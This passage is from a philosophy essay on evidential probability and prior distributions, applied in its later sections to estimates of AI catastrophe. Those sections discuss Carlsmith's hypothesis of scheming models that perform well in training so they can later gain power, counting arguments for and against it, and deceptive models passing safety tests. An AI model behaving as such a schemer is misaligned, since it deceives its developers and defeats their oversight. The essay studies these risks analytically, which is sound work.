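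She wouldn't know this if the hand were anywhere else. If it were at 21, for example, she would know only that it was somewhere from 16 to 26, so for all she knew it might be at 26. Of the 11 positions she can't exclude, there is therefore only one, the true one, at which she knows that the hand is from 15 to 25. All 11 are equally probable, so:

**probability that she knows the strongest thing she knows = 1 / (2*h* + 1) = 1/11**

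This is about 9%. Now suppose that the clock has 600 positions instead of 60, while her eyesight stays the same. Then *h* is 50, and the probability falls to 1/101, or about 1%. She still knows the range, although on her evidence it is almost certain that she doesn't.

Setting a stricter standard for knowledge doesn't avoid this result, because it would make *h* larger and the probability even lower. Rejecting E=K doesn't avoid it either, as long as the viewer's evidence leaves several positions of the hand open. Williamson also considers the case where she is unsure how wide her margin is. If it is equally likely to be wider or narrower than she needs, the probability that she knows the strongest thing she knows about the hand is still at most 1/2, and may be close to 0. His models assume that she draws every logical consequence of what she knows, but he thinks this assumption is harmless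 here, since reasoning less well wouldn't compensate for her poor eyesight.

It does help to make a weaker claim. With 60 positions, *h* = 5 and the hand at 20, she knows every claim in this table:

| What she knows about the hand | Positions, of the 11 she can't exclude, at which she would know it | Probability that she knows it |
|---|---|---|
| It is from 15 to 25 | 1 | 9% |
| It is from 13 to 27 | 5 | 45% |
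| It is from 11 to 29 | 9 | 82% |
| It is from 10 to 30 | 11 | 100% |

The uncertainty grows when a person relies on many facts at once. In another of Williamson's models, someone knows each of many independent facts, and for each it is very probable on her evidence that she knows it. If this probability is 99% for each of 100 facts, the probability that she knows all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 500 facts, it is under 1%, even though in the model she knows them all. *K* contains very many facts, so a person who tried to list them would probably have good reason to suspect a mistake, even if the list contained none.

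### Keeping the KK principle

Some philosophers hold that whenever you have a piece of evidence, you also have the evidence that you have it. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, explains why this conflicts with two natural assumptions about the clock. One is that the strongest thing the viewer learns is that the hand is from 15 to 25. The other is that she knows her eyesight well enough to know that if the hand were exactly at 25, she couldn't tell that it was no further than 25.

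By the first assumption, her evidence includes the proposition that the hand is no further than 25. If her evidence also includes the fact that she has this evidence, she can work out that the hand isn't exactly at 25, because if it were, she couldn't have told that it was no further than 25. But that is more than the first assumption allows her to learn.

According to Gallow, Robert Stalnaker and Bernhard Salow give up the assumption about what she knows of her eyesight. But they then have to allow that, for all she knows, the hand is at the edge of the range she has identified, in which case she could rule out 26 when the hand was at 25. This is hard to accept if neighbouring positions look the same to her.

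Gallow also describes Salow's argument that denying the KK principle for evidence has a serious drawback too. Suppose you want to believe that you are popular, and the probability that you are is 1/3. You ask a friend who knows the truth to put a ball under the middle one of three cups if you are popular. If you aren't, the friend tosses a coin to choose between the left cup and the right. The friend then lifts an empty cup, but never the middle one. If all you learn is that the ball isn't under the left cup, or all you learn is that it isn't under the right, the probability that it is under the middle cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. You can therefore be sure in advance that the game will make you more confident of being popular. If you keep playing, the probability rises to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9.

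This normally doesn't work, because you also know which cup your friend lifted. If your friend lifts the left cup, say, you know that they would do so only half the time if the ball were under the middle cup, but always if it were under the right one. Taking this into account keeps the probability that you are popular at 1/3. The game deceives you only if you learn that a cup is empty without learning that you have learned this. Salow concludes that evidence can't work like that.

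Williamson could reply that someone who sees a friend lift the left cup almost always knows which cup it was, so people can't arrange such games whenever they like. But his own model has a milder version of the problem. Before the observer looks at the panel, the probability that the light is in the middle is 1/3. After she looks, it is 1/2 if the light is on the left or right, and 1/3 if it is in the middle. The average over the three positions is 4/9, so she can expect looking to make the middle more probable, which is odd for a fair inquiry.

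### Whether such evidence can guide anyone

We want evidence to guide what we believe and do, and it is hard to see how it can if we don't know what our evidence is. Williamson replies that other theories of evidence face the same difficulty. Even if our evidence were only what we observe in our own minds, we would often be unsure what it included, because thoughts and feelings are fleeting and unclear. He says he finds it easier to judge his surroundings than his inner life.

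Williamson also accepts some uncomfortable consequences. Suppose it is rational for Hamlet to act if and only if he knows a particular fact. He knows it, but his evidence makes it almost certain that he doesn't. In Williamson's view, it is still rational for Hamlet to act, and if he doesn't, he has a good excuse but not a justification. Williamson doesn't think a theory of knowledge should guarantee that rational people are never in this position.

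*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) asks what it means to defer to an expert who may be unsure of being the expert, and counts a person's current evidence as such an expert. Under a common rule, if you suppose that the expert's probability for something is 70%, your probability on that supposition should also be 70%. This rule can fail in the case of the three-position light. Suppose the light is on the left, and the observer considers the possibility that her evidence makes "not on the right" 2/3 probable. Her evidence would do so only if the light were in the middle. On that supposition, the light is certainly not on the right, so her probability should be 1, not 2/3.

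Under a popular revision, you should adopt the probabilities the expert would have after learning what their own probabilities were. Dorst and colleagues think this is too lenient. Suppose an adviser always gives 80% to the false one of two possibilities. If the adviser learned which one they had given 80%, they could work out that the other was true, so the revised rule lets you count as deferring to them even though you would be foolish to let them bet for you.

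Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert if, for every decision, you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

The light example fails this test too. Suppose a bet pays £1 if the light is in the middle and costs 90p if it isn't. Before looking, the observer should refuse, since she has only a 1/3 chance of winning. If the light is on the left or the right, then after looking she will give the middle a probability of 1/2, accept the bet and lose 90p. If the light is in the middle, her probability will stay at 1/3 and she will refuse a bet she would have won. For this bet, she would do better to decide before she looks. The model shows that evidential probabilities can be a bad guide even for someone who calculates them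 correctly, though Williamson can reply that it is highly simplified.

### Planning for one's own mistakes

Gallow looks for a way of updating that allows for such mistakes. He imagines a clock with four positions, each equally likely before anyone looks. When the hand is at 2, a person has an 80% chance of responding as she planned to for 2, and a 10% chance each of responding as she planned to for 1 or 3. The other positions work the same way. Gallow calculates that her credences will be most accurate on average if, when she responds as she planned to for 2, she is 80% confident that the hand is at 2 and 10% confident each of 1 and 3. If she conditioned on the hand's not being at 4, she would give each of those three positions 1/3. Unlike conditioning, Gallow's rule never lets people expect in advance that an inquiry will make them more confident of something.

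Conditioning can still be the best plan when we allow for mistakes. In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) consider a clock with twelve positions and a viewer who is equally likely to guess the hand's true position or either of its neighbours. They find that her best plan is to condition on the hand's being at one of those three positions, although she will often condition on the wrong three.

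They get a different result for someone waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a stranger who looks similar. She always recognises her friend, but when a stranger comes in she guesses, and half the time she feels just as sure that it is her friend. If she plans to be certain when it is her friend and 50% confident when it isn't, she will be certain of a falsehood half the time that a stranger comes in.

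Three things can happen. With probability 1/2, her friend comes in and she takes them for her friend. With probability 1/4, a stranger comes in and she takes them for her friend, and with probability 1/4, a stranger comes in and she takes them for a stranger. So when she thinks it is her friend, she is right two times out of three. Her best plan is to be 2/3 confident that it is her friend when she thinks it is, and certain that it is a stranger when she thinks it is one.

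If E=K and she knows that it is her friend, the probability on her evidence is 1, not 2/3. Williamson can say that Isaacs and Russell are evaluating habits of belief, not what the evidence supports. But then someone who wants accurate credences may do better not to aim at evidential probability.

A speaker at Oxford's Jowett Society (2018) argued that, if people can be unsure what their evidence is, those who plan to update by conditioning may accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. Schultheis, in *Accurate Updating*, argues that philosophers with views like Williamson's must deny either that conditioning is the rational way to update or that the rational way to update is the one with the highest expected accuracy. Schultheis accepts this conclusion but thinks earlier arguments for it relied on assumptions these philosophers reject. Williamson defines evidential probability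 by conditioning, so he would presumably deny the claim about accuracy.

### Mistakes and ranges in p(doom)

Suppose Leila wants to state the probability of an AI catastrophe on her evidence. A catastrophe is 1% likely if a certain monitoring method reliably catches AI systems that try to deceive people, and 13% likely if it doesn't, given everything else she knows. She has read good studies of the method, and she does in fact know from them that it is reliable. So the probability on her evidence is 1%.

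But Leila isn't in a position to know that she knows this, because the studies were only just good enough. If they had been slightly worse, she wouldn't have known that the method was reliable, and her evidence would have made its reliability only 2/3 probable. The probability of catastrophe would then have been (2/3 × 1%) + (1/3 × 13%), or 5%.

If Leila cautiously assumes that she doesn't know, she will say 5% and be wrong, even though she is sincere and has calculated correctly. If she thinks it equally likely that she knows and that she doesn't, she might take the average and say 3%, which isn't the probability on her evidence whether or not she knows.

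Leila could instead say "between 1% and 5%" to express her doubt about what she knows. But other people might give the same range because they are unsure about the initial distribution, and nobody could tell the difference from the numbers alone. It would be clearer for her to say that her figure is 1% if the studies are good enough to give her knowledge, and 5% if they aren't. Readers could then see that checking the studies is the way to settle which figure is right.

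Other people may be better able than Leila to tell what her evidence is. Someone who ran the studies might know how reliable they were, and therefore that Leila knows the method works. On E=K, people have no special authority about the probability of a hypothesis on their own evidence, so a reviewer can sometimes correct a figure without telling its author anything new about AI.

Leila could also rely on a weaker claim, such as that the method catches most attempts at deception. She may well know that she knows this, just as the viewer of the clock can be sure she knows the hand is between 10 and 30. But if she leaves out the stronger claim, which she also knows, her figure will probably be too high.

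## What the initial distribution is supposed to be

Leila's figures for a catastrophe, 1% if the monitoring method works and 13% if it doesn't, depend on the initial distribution, *P*, as well as on what she knows. Her knowledge rules out some possibilities, but the relative probabilities of the rest come from *P*. This caused no difficulty in the examples with clocks and lights, where every position started out equally probable. Nobody has a list of equally probable futures for AI, so it matters what *P* is and how much anyone can say about it.

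### What Williamson commits himself to

In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson says that *P* measures "something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation". As Eder notes, he doesn't give a fully worked-out account of it. But he does make several definite claims about it.

*P* is nobody's credence, actual or hypothetical, so it gives a probability to every proposition, including those that no one has ever considered. Although *P* comes first in the calculation, it needn't match the probabilities on anyone's evidence at any time, since a person may have some evidence at every moment of their life. Eder points out that Patrick Maher's "inductive probability" is very similar, and that Maher too gives it a different role from credence.

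*P* obeys the standard axioms of probability:

- No proposition has a negative probability.
- Every logical truth has a probability of 1.
- If two propositions can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Williamson also holds that *P* can't be defined by the form of sentences, which is how Rudolf Carnap had hoped to define it. He cites a puzzle Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. Call something "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before 2031, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" have the same form, but no sensible person expects the emeralds first examined in 2031 to be blue, as the second sentence implies.

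Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, points out that both hypotheses entail what we have observed, so the observations raise the probability of both. They raise both by the same factor, so if "green" was initially a thousand times as probable as "grue", it still is after a million emeralds. It can be more probable now only if *P* assigned it a higher probability at the start. Likewise, the fact that AI hasn't killed everyone so far can't change the odds between "AI will never kill everyone" and "AI will kill everyone in 2031".

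Williamson says that what counts as intrinsically plausible can vary with context, perhaps in the way that what counts as tall does. He doesn't say how much it can vary or what it depends on. So it seems that two people with the same knowledge, one at a meeting of insurers and the other in a philosophy seminar, could give different probabilities for the same catastrophe and both be right.

### Theorizing with a vague notion

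Williamson admits that this description of *P* is "blatantly vague". He replies that mathematicians would have had to abandon set theory if someone had required a precise definition of "set" first. They started from a rough idea and came to understand it better by working out a theory.

He also argues that his rivals are no better off. Bayesians who start from personal credences can define them fairly precisely in terms of bets. But with a strange enough starting point, one can reach almost any conclusion from a finite body of evidence. So when Bayesians explain how evidence supports a theory, they assume that people start with "reasonable" credences, and they judge what is reasonable by what seems plausible. In his later handbook chapter, Williamson still sets aside the question of which distribution is the relevant one, and says that the way to defeat a theory of evidence is to produce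 a better one.

Williamson mainly compares probability with possibility. The concept of possibility is vague, and we can't define it by the form of sentences, but we could hardly do without it. We also know some exact rules about it. For example, "A or B" is possible if and only if A is possible or B is possible. He suggests that probability is in much the same position.

The comparison does show that a vague notion can have an exact structure. We can be sure that a hypothesis is no more probable than anything it entails, even if we can't put a number on either. But the comparison gives much less support to the idea that we can find the numbers. We can often learn by observation whether something is possible. A traveller who sees a black swan knows that black swans are possible. We can't learn in this way that the initial probability of a hypothesis is 1/1,000 and not 1/10, because *P* comes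 before all observation.

The axioms don't provide the numbers either. A distribution that gave probability 1 to a single possibility, in which AI kills everyone next Tuesday, would satisfy every axiom.

One could reasonably extend the comparison to rankings, since some possibilities seem more far-fetched than others, but the same ranking is compatible with very different probabilities. If exactly one of three hypotheses is true and catastrophe is the least plausible, its probability could be 30% or one in a billion.

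### The Riemann hypothesis had probability 1

The axioms give logical truths a probability of 1 before anyone investigates anything. On Williamson's account, mathematical truths also have a probability of 1, since they too are true in every possibility. Mathematical falsehoods have a probability of 0, and no evidence can change either value.

Two results from late 2026 show how odd this is. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, and it has important consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. On Williamson's account, the proof didn't raise the hypothesis's probability, which was already 1 for everyone, including people who had never heard of it.

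3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true by choosing which of its variables are true. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists had relied on this hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard too. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). So the hypothesis had a probability of 0 on the evidence of everyone who had relied on it.

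It is hard to see how this 0 could have helped a computer scientist in 2025 who wanted to know whether the long failure to find a much faster method was a good reason to rely on the hypothesis. To find out that its probability was 0, she would have had to refute it herself. If people's credences ought to match the evidential probabilities, she ought to have been certain that the hypothesis was false. By that standard, an expert who was 90% confident of it did worse than someone who rejected it for no good reason.

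The account also conflicts with what mathematicians ordinarily call evidence. Computers have checked trillions of cases of the Riemann hypothesis without finding an exception, and most people would call that evidence for the hypothesis. But by Williamson's probabilistic definition, evidence for a hypothesis has to raise its probability. A true mathematical conjecture already has probability 1 on his account, so nothing can be evidence for it. Yet Williamson writes in *Knowledge and Its Limits* that our evidence for a mathematical conjecture may consist of mathematical knowledge.

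Williamson accepts that his approach loses some detail here but thinks the simplicity and power of the mathematics are worth it. He also denies that we have to be certain of whatever has an evidential probability of 1. No sensible person would stake their life against a penny on a complicated logical truth. Eder mentions that David Christensen goes further and argues that even ideally rational agents can doubt their own logical abilities, and so be less than certain of a logical truth. Williamson could agree, since *P* isn't a credence. But the computer scientist would still lack a probability that allows for what she doesn't know about mathematics.

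This can affect the probability of an AI catastrophe too. A forecaster might correctly say 6% if she knew there was a fast method for breaking a certain code, and 2% if she knew there wasn't. Whether there is such a method is a mathematical question, so the probability on her evidence is already either 6% or 2%. She may sensibly use 4% when she has to make a decision, as Amy did with 50% for her package, but 4% isn't the evidential probability.

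### Equal probabilities for equal cases

The best-known way to give *P* more content is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives if there is no known reason to favour any of them. If a prize is behind one of three doors, for example, each door gets 1/3.

However, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Resurrecting Logical Probability* discusses an urn with white, red and blue balls. The probability of drawing white seems to be 1/3 if the alternatives are white, red and blue, but 1/2 if they are white and not white.

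The right alternatives are less obvious in an example from Bas van Fraassen than in the case of the three colours. In the example, which Eagle (2023) examines in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, a factory makes metal cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm long, and we know nothing else about them. How probable is it that a cube's edge is at least 2 cm?

| Quantity spread evenly over its range | Full range | Range for edges of at least 2 cm | Probability |
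|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | 1 to 3 cm | 2 to 3 cm | 1/2, or 50% |
| Area of a face | 1 to 9 cm² | 4 to 9 cm² | 5/8, or 63% |
| Volume | 1 to 27 cm³ | 8 to 27 cm³ | 19/26, or 73% |

All three rows are about the same cubes. Requiring that changes of scale make no difference gives a single answer. An edge between 1 and 1.5 cm is then as probable as one between 2 and 3 cm, because in both ranges the longest edge is one and a half times the shortest. That probability is (log 3 − log 2) / (log 3 − log 1), or about 37%, whether one starts from edges, areas or volumes. Eagle objects that we need to know something about a problem to say which changes make no difference to it. The principle of indifference was supposed to help people who lack such knowledge.

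Roger White defends the principle by arguing that it isn't the source of the mistake. Suppose a square tile has sides of up to 2 metres. We seem to have no more reason to expect a side under 1 metre than a longer one, and no reason to favour any of the area ranges 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 square metres over the others. But the side is under 1 metre exactly when the area is under 1 square metre. So the evidence supports areas of 0–1 and 1–4 equally, and it also supports areas of 0–1 and 1–2 equally. It would then have to support areas of 1–2 and 1–4 equally, which is absurd.

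This contradiction arises without any mention of probabilities, so White concludes that we misjudged what the evidence supports. Meacham argues that White's defence fails. Even if it succeeds, we can't use the principle to find *P* until we know which of those judgements was wrong.

A more general principle is to choose the distribution with *maximum entropy*, roughly the one spread most evenly while still fitting the evidence. The result also depends on how we describe the problem. If outcome A is known to have a probability of 50%, and either B or C will happen otherwise, then B and C get 25% each. But if we divide C into two outcomes, those two and B get about 17% each, and the total for C rises to 33%.

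Indifference can even prevent people from learning. Suppose a machine prints nine letters, each A or B. If all 512 possible sequences start out equally probable, then after eight Bs in a row the probability that the ninth letter is B is still 1/2.

Carnap proposed a different rule, which first gives equal probabilities to the ten possible totals of Bs, from none to nine, and then divides each total's share equally among its sequences. The sequence of nine Bs gets 1/10. There are nine sequences with exactly eight Bs, so each of them gets 1/90. After eight Bs in a row, the probability of another is (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/90), or 9/10. This seems much more reasonable, but indifference alone doesn't favour either rule. We prefer Carnap's because we already think a long run of Bs is a sign of more to come.

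### Simplicity and known chances

Swinburne, in *Epistemic Justification*, agrees with Williamson that we need an intrinsic probability for every proposition, independent of experience. He thinks this probability depends largely on simplicity. Other things being equal, a hypothesis is more probable if it involves fewer things, fewer kinds of things and simpler laws. This explains why scientists draw a smooth curve through their measurements when infinitely many wiggly ones would also fit.

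Simplicity, too, favours "green" over "grue" only if we assume that green corresponds to a real resemblance between things and grue doesn't. We define "grue" using a date, but people who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would have to use a date to define "green". The assumption is plausible, but we can't learn it from the form of the words.

It is also unclear how much difference simplicity should make. A theory with two laws might be half as probable as a theory with one, or a thousand times less probable. And simplicity can't override the axioms of probability. "All planets move in circles" is simpler than "All planets move in circles or ellipses", but it can't be more probable, because it entails the other.

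We can say most about *P* when a hypothesis specifies chances. If all you know about an event is that it has a 30% chance of happening, its probability should be 30%. Meacham describes principles like this as the most widely accepted constraints on rational belief beyond the basic Bayesian ones. Titelbaum (2024) explains that many scientific hypotheses specify the chance of an experimental result, which settles how probable that result is if the hypothesis is true. For example, if a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads on each toss, the probability of ten heads in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

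The initial probability of the hypothesis still has to come from somewhere else. So does the probability of ten heads if the hypothesis is false, because the coin could then be fair, double-headed or anything in between.

Even this principle can conflict with indifference. A coin with a 90% chance of heads can land in two ways, and if indifference made both equally probable, the probability of heads would be 50% instead of 90%. Gallow (2022), in *Indifference to anti-Humean chances*, argues that no initial distribution can satisfy both principles if chances are something beyond the pattern of what actually happens. One response is to apply indifference only to descriptions of what happens that don't mention chances. But if that makes every sequence of letters from the machine equally probable, we again can't learn from eight Bs in a row.

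### One correct starting point or several

Van Fraassen considers it settled that neither the principle of indifference nor any other logical principle determines a unique set of probabilities. If he is right, there may be no single correct *P*. Defenders of *uniqueness* hold that a body of evidence fixes one rational degree of belief, while *permissivists* hold that it can allow several. Moderate permissivists rule out some starting points, such as those that favour grue, but extreme permissivists accept any that obeys the probability axioms.

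Meacham describes one of the strongest reasons for permissivism, using the case of someone who has just come into existence and has no evidence at all. It is hard to believe that rationality requires this person to be exactly 70% confident, or 10%, or any other exact figure, that there are several thousand chickens nearby.

Williamson can reply that *P* isn't what a newly created person should believe. But he assumes that *P* assigns every proposition a real-number probability, including the one about the chickens, and he doesn't explain why that number should be 0.1 and not 0.7. Eagle notes that some defenders of uniqueness accept that there is a right answer which people can't generally discover. This view is coherent, but it doesn't help anyone who has to produce a figure.

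People can also update as Williamson does without accepting a single objective *P*. Meacham explains in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* that several authors have adopted a rule that starts again from an initial distribution, or ur-prior, partly to deal with lost evidence. But they interpret the ur-prior in different ways, and those interpretations solve different problems.

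One argument against permissivism is that it makes beliefs arbitrary. A scientist may realise that if she had gone to a different graduate school, she would now think the same evidence pointed the other way. Eagle, a permissivist, replies that adopting a standard of evidence means regarding it as a good guide to the truth, and that nobody can compare standards from a completely neutral position. The scientist can therefore think she was lucky in her training. Eagle admits that it is unsettling for scientific rationality to involve luck.

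On his own view, how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis is relative to a probability distribution, which the conversational context often supplies. It can be an objective fact that the evidence makes *h* 80% probable on that distribution, but logic doesn't require us to use that distribution. Williamson's view may be closer to this than it seems, depending on how much he lets plausibility vary with context.

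Pettigrew's *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2021) defends a more radical permissivism, on which different people may rationally take different risks with their beliefs. His *Lecture 2* (2025), from the John Locke Lectures at Oxford, illustrates this with a character called Verity. She has no evidence about whether something is red, blue or yellow, but is 90% confident that it is red and 5% confident of each of the others. When her friend Kingdon calls this irrational, she replies that she is a risk-seeker.

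The Brier score measures how inaccurate a person's credences are by adding up the squared differences between them and the truth, so a lower score is better. Someone who gives each colour 1/3 scores 0.67 whatever the colour is. Verity scores a nearly perfect 0.015 if it is red, but 1.715 if it isn't. In Pettigrew's view, she may rationally take that gamble, and another risk-seeker could equally well be 90% confident of blue.

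He also asks what would be bad about having credences that don't match the evidential probabilities. If nothing would, it is unclear why we should care about evidential probabilities. He suggests that we talk as if some hypotheses were intrinsically plausible because people tend to start from similar credences. This may be because they have similar minds or attitudes to risk, or because it is useful for a community to agree. This would explain why we can rarely give an exact figure for how plausible something is.

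But Pettigrew's explanation has trouble accounting for shared mistakes. If everyone in a community came to find a conspiracy theory intrinsically plausible, we would still want to say that they were wrong about how well their evidence supported it. Williamson can easily say this, but Pettigrew can say only that *we* find the theory implausible, because on his view there is no objective measure of plausibility for the community to get wrong.

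The two philosophers also disagree about how to treat possibilities that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose Verity assumes that Kingdon is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then realises that Kingdon might be a leftist. Pettigrew thinks she should choose new initial credences for all four possibilities and condition them on everything she has learned. Williamson's *P* already covers the fourth possibility, so the probability on her evidence doesn't change when she thinks of it. If she had calculated that probability without the fourth possibility, her answer may have been wrong.

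### When the starting point makes a difference

How much all this matters depends on the strength of the evidence. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds. Odds of 10 to 1 on a hypothesis mean that it is ten times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 10/11, or 91%. The rule is:

**odds on *h* given *e* = initial odds on *h* × *P*(*e* given *h*) / *P*(*e* given not-*h*)**

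The fraction at the end measures how strongly the evidence favours *h*. If *e* is ten times as probable when *h* is true as when it is false, it favours *h* by 10 to 1. The table compares people who start with odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 1,000:

| How strongly the evidence favours *h* | Probability of *h* from initial odds of 1 to 1 | Probability of *h* from initial odds of 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
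| No evidence either way | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 1% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 91% |
| 10,000,000 to 1 | 99.99999% | 99.99% |

When the evidence favours *h* by 10 to 1, the probability of *h* on that evidence depends almost entirely on its initial probability. A moderate permissivist may say that 91% and 1% are both rational. Williamson has to say that at most one of them is right in a given context, but he offers no way to tell which, if either.

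When the evidence favours *h* by 10,000 to 1, both people think *h* is probably true, and for many purposes they no longer need to settle their disagreement. But they might still need to if being wrong would be terrible. If *h* is the hypothesis that an AI system is safe, the first person now gives a probability of about 0.01% that it isn't, and the second gives about 9%, which is about 900 times as high. More evidence for *h* would lower both probabilities, but the second person's odds on danger would stay 1,000 times the first's.

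Permissivists sometimes point to theorems showing that people who share more and more evidence will eventually agree. Eagle replies that these apply only to people who assign probability 0 to the same hypotheses, and that they don't show how long agreement will take. Williamson similarly objects that the theorems describe what happens in the limit and imply nothing about where we are now.

The table also assumes that both people agree on how strongly the evidence favours *h*, but this can depend on *P* too. Suppose two engineers test whether a model is safe. They agree that a safe model always passes, a deceptive one passes 90% of the time and a careless one passes 10% of the time. One engineer thinks 90% of unsafe models are deceptive and the rest careless, so she gives an unsafe model an 82% chance of passing (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%), and a pass favours safety by only about 1.2 to 1. The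 other thinks 90% are careless and the rest deceptive, so he gives an unsafe model an 18% chance of passing, and the same pass favours safety by about 5.6 to 1.

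## Attempts to set initial probabilities for AI catastrophe

The two engineers drew different conclusions from the same test because they started with different views about how many unsafe models are deceptive. Several well-known arguments about AI risk are attempts to settle questions like that before anyone tests a particular model. Few of these arguments refer to an initial distribution, but each needs one or a substitute for it.

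### Counting goals

AI companies train models by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's internal settings, or weights, to raise its score, or reward. Suppose this produces a capable model that pursues some goal and earns a high reward. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks how likely this model is to be a *schemer*, a model that does well in training in order to gain power later for itself or other AIs.

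Suppose the developers reward the model for collecting gold coins. If it isn't a schemer, it has to want something quite specific to do well: gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness. Whatever its goal, it has a reason to collect coins for now, so that the developers don't change that goal before it can act on it. Far more goals are therefore compatible with high reward if the model schemes than if it doesn't. According to the *strict counting argument*, this means that training will probably produce a schemer.

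The argument gives equal weight to each individual goal, or to each model that has one. Carlsmith doubts this, and compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner. Suppose a city has ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. If each restaurant is equally likely, the probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 10/12, or 83%. But Bob may choose a cuisine first, and if each cuisine is equally likely, the probability is 33%. Similarly, training may favour one class of models over another, regardless of how many models are in each.

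The choice makes an enormous difference. The first row below uses a ratio that Carlsmith made up for illustration, and the last uses his own classification of models that earn high reward:

| What gets equal weight | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Each goal, with 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal | Almost 100% |
| "Schemer" and "not a schemer" | 50% |
| Models that want what the developers reward, models that want something that goes with it, models that want the reward itself, and schemers | 25% |

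Carlsmith's own estimate is also about 25%, but he doesn't reach it by dividing by four. The estimate is his credence that a somewhat better-than-human model would be scheming if developers used the basic methods of 2023 and the model had coherent goals and understood its situation. It isn't a probability of catastrophe, since a schemer might never get the chance to do serious harm.

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so unless we have a good reason to think that training will avoid them, we should take the possibility seriously. He admits that this argument is unprincipled and informal, but the number of goals still matters to him. For example, he gives very little weight to the possibility that a model does well in training because it wants its developers to get a raise, since so few goals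 would lead a model to do this.

Even an initial ratio of 2^100 to 1 in favour of schemers might not matter much. If each step of training can halve the range of goals still in play, a hundred steps are enough to cancel it, and Carlsmith thinks a large training run might have more than a million. But if schemers and non-schemers earn the same reward and nothing else in training favours either, the odds stay the same however many steps there are. Carlsmith hopes that training will favour non-schemers, because a schemer has to spend extra effort working out how to gain power. Counting goals can't show whether that effort reduces a schemer's reward enough, because that depends on how training works.

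### The same argument about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack both versions with a parody. Suppose a network learns to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs, and a function that fits the examples can give any answers to the rest, so nearly all the functions that fit are useless for addition. By the logic of the counting argument, training should produce a network that overfits, meaning that it memorises the examples and fails on new problems. But networks trained on this task also do well on problems they haven't seen.

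Networks can represent the useless functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks to fail on new cases. These networks were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on anything else. Some of them had weights very close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of new cases right. So training is much more likely to produce some kinds of network than others, and not in proportion to how many of each kind there are.

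Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is very low, "perhaps 0.1% or less". The parody doesn't support that figure, because even if it defeats an argument for a high probability, it gives us no argument for a low one. That would take good evidence that training avoids schemers. Belrose and Pope briefly suggest some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This kind of evidence could support a low probability, but it would have to be very strong to justify odds of 999 to 1 against scheming.

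The evidence against overfitting doesn't count against scheming in the same way. We know that networks don't overfit badly because they do well on new problems, but a scheming network would also do well on new problems as long as it thought its developers were watching.

### What to count

Some replies to Belrose and Pope accept that counting functions gives the wrong answer, but say that one should instead count the settings of a network's weights. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have more such settings than complicated ones.

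Equal weights for functions and equal weights for settings can give very different probabilities, as a toy machine with ten switches illustrates. If the first switch is off, the other nine do nothing and the machine adds correctly. If it is on, each setting of the other nine gives a different set of wrong answers. The machine can therefore compute 513 functions, only one of which is addition, so equal weights for functions give addition a probability of 0.2%. But the machine adds correctly in 512 of its 1,024 settings, so equal weights for settings give 50%. Counting settings can thus lead us to predict that networks will learn to add.

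The implications of such a count for scheming are less clear. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that "the goal is", followed by whatever random data comes next, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". If short specifications are more probable, the model will probably have a random goal, and a capable model with a random goal has a reason to scheme. The same commenter concedes that deception takes more computation than honesty, so a distribution that favours fast programs over short ones would make scheming less probable, though perhaps only slightly. Another commenter asks what counting adds once we weight the possibilities by simplicity. That seems a fair question, because the disputed weights then determine the answer.

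*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) argues that a randomly chosen AI goal is no better defined than a line drawn at random across a circle. As with van Fraassen's cubes, the answer depends on how one makes the random choice, and the probability that the line is longer than a certain length can be 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4.

A commenter objects that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of dividing the possibilities, unless somebody deliberately built in information about human values. The post's author replies that this is just a counting argument about counting arguments. The commenter may well be right about networks with random weights, but such networks can rarely do addition either, and nobody plans to release one. The author compares this to evolution, which produced plenty of intelligent creatures with legs even though very few of the possible sets of DNA for a creature at least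 as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs.

One commenter gives an invented example in which a superintelligent network with random weights has a one in 10^9,999 chance of being friendly, but training might raise that chance to about 50%. If training can make that much difference, we can infer very little about the final probability from how rare friendly goals are at the start.

### Evidence about training

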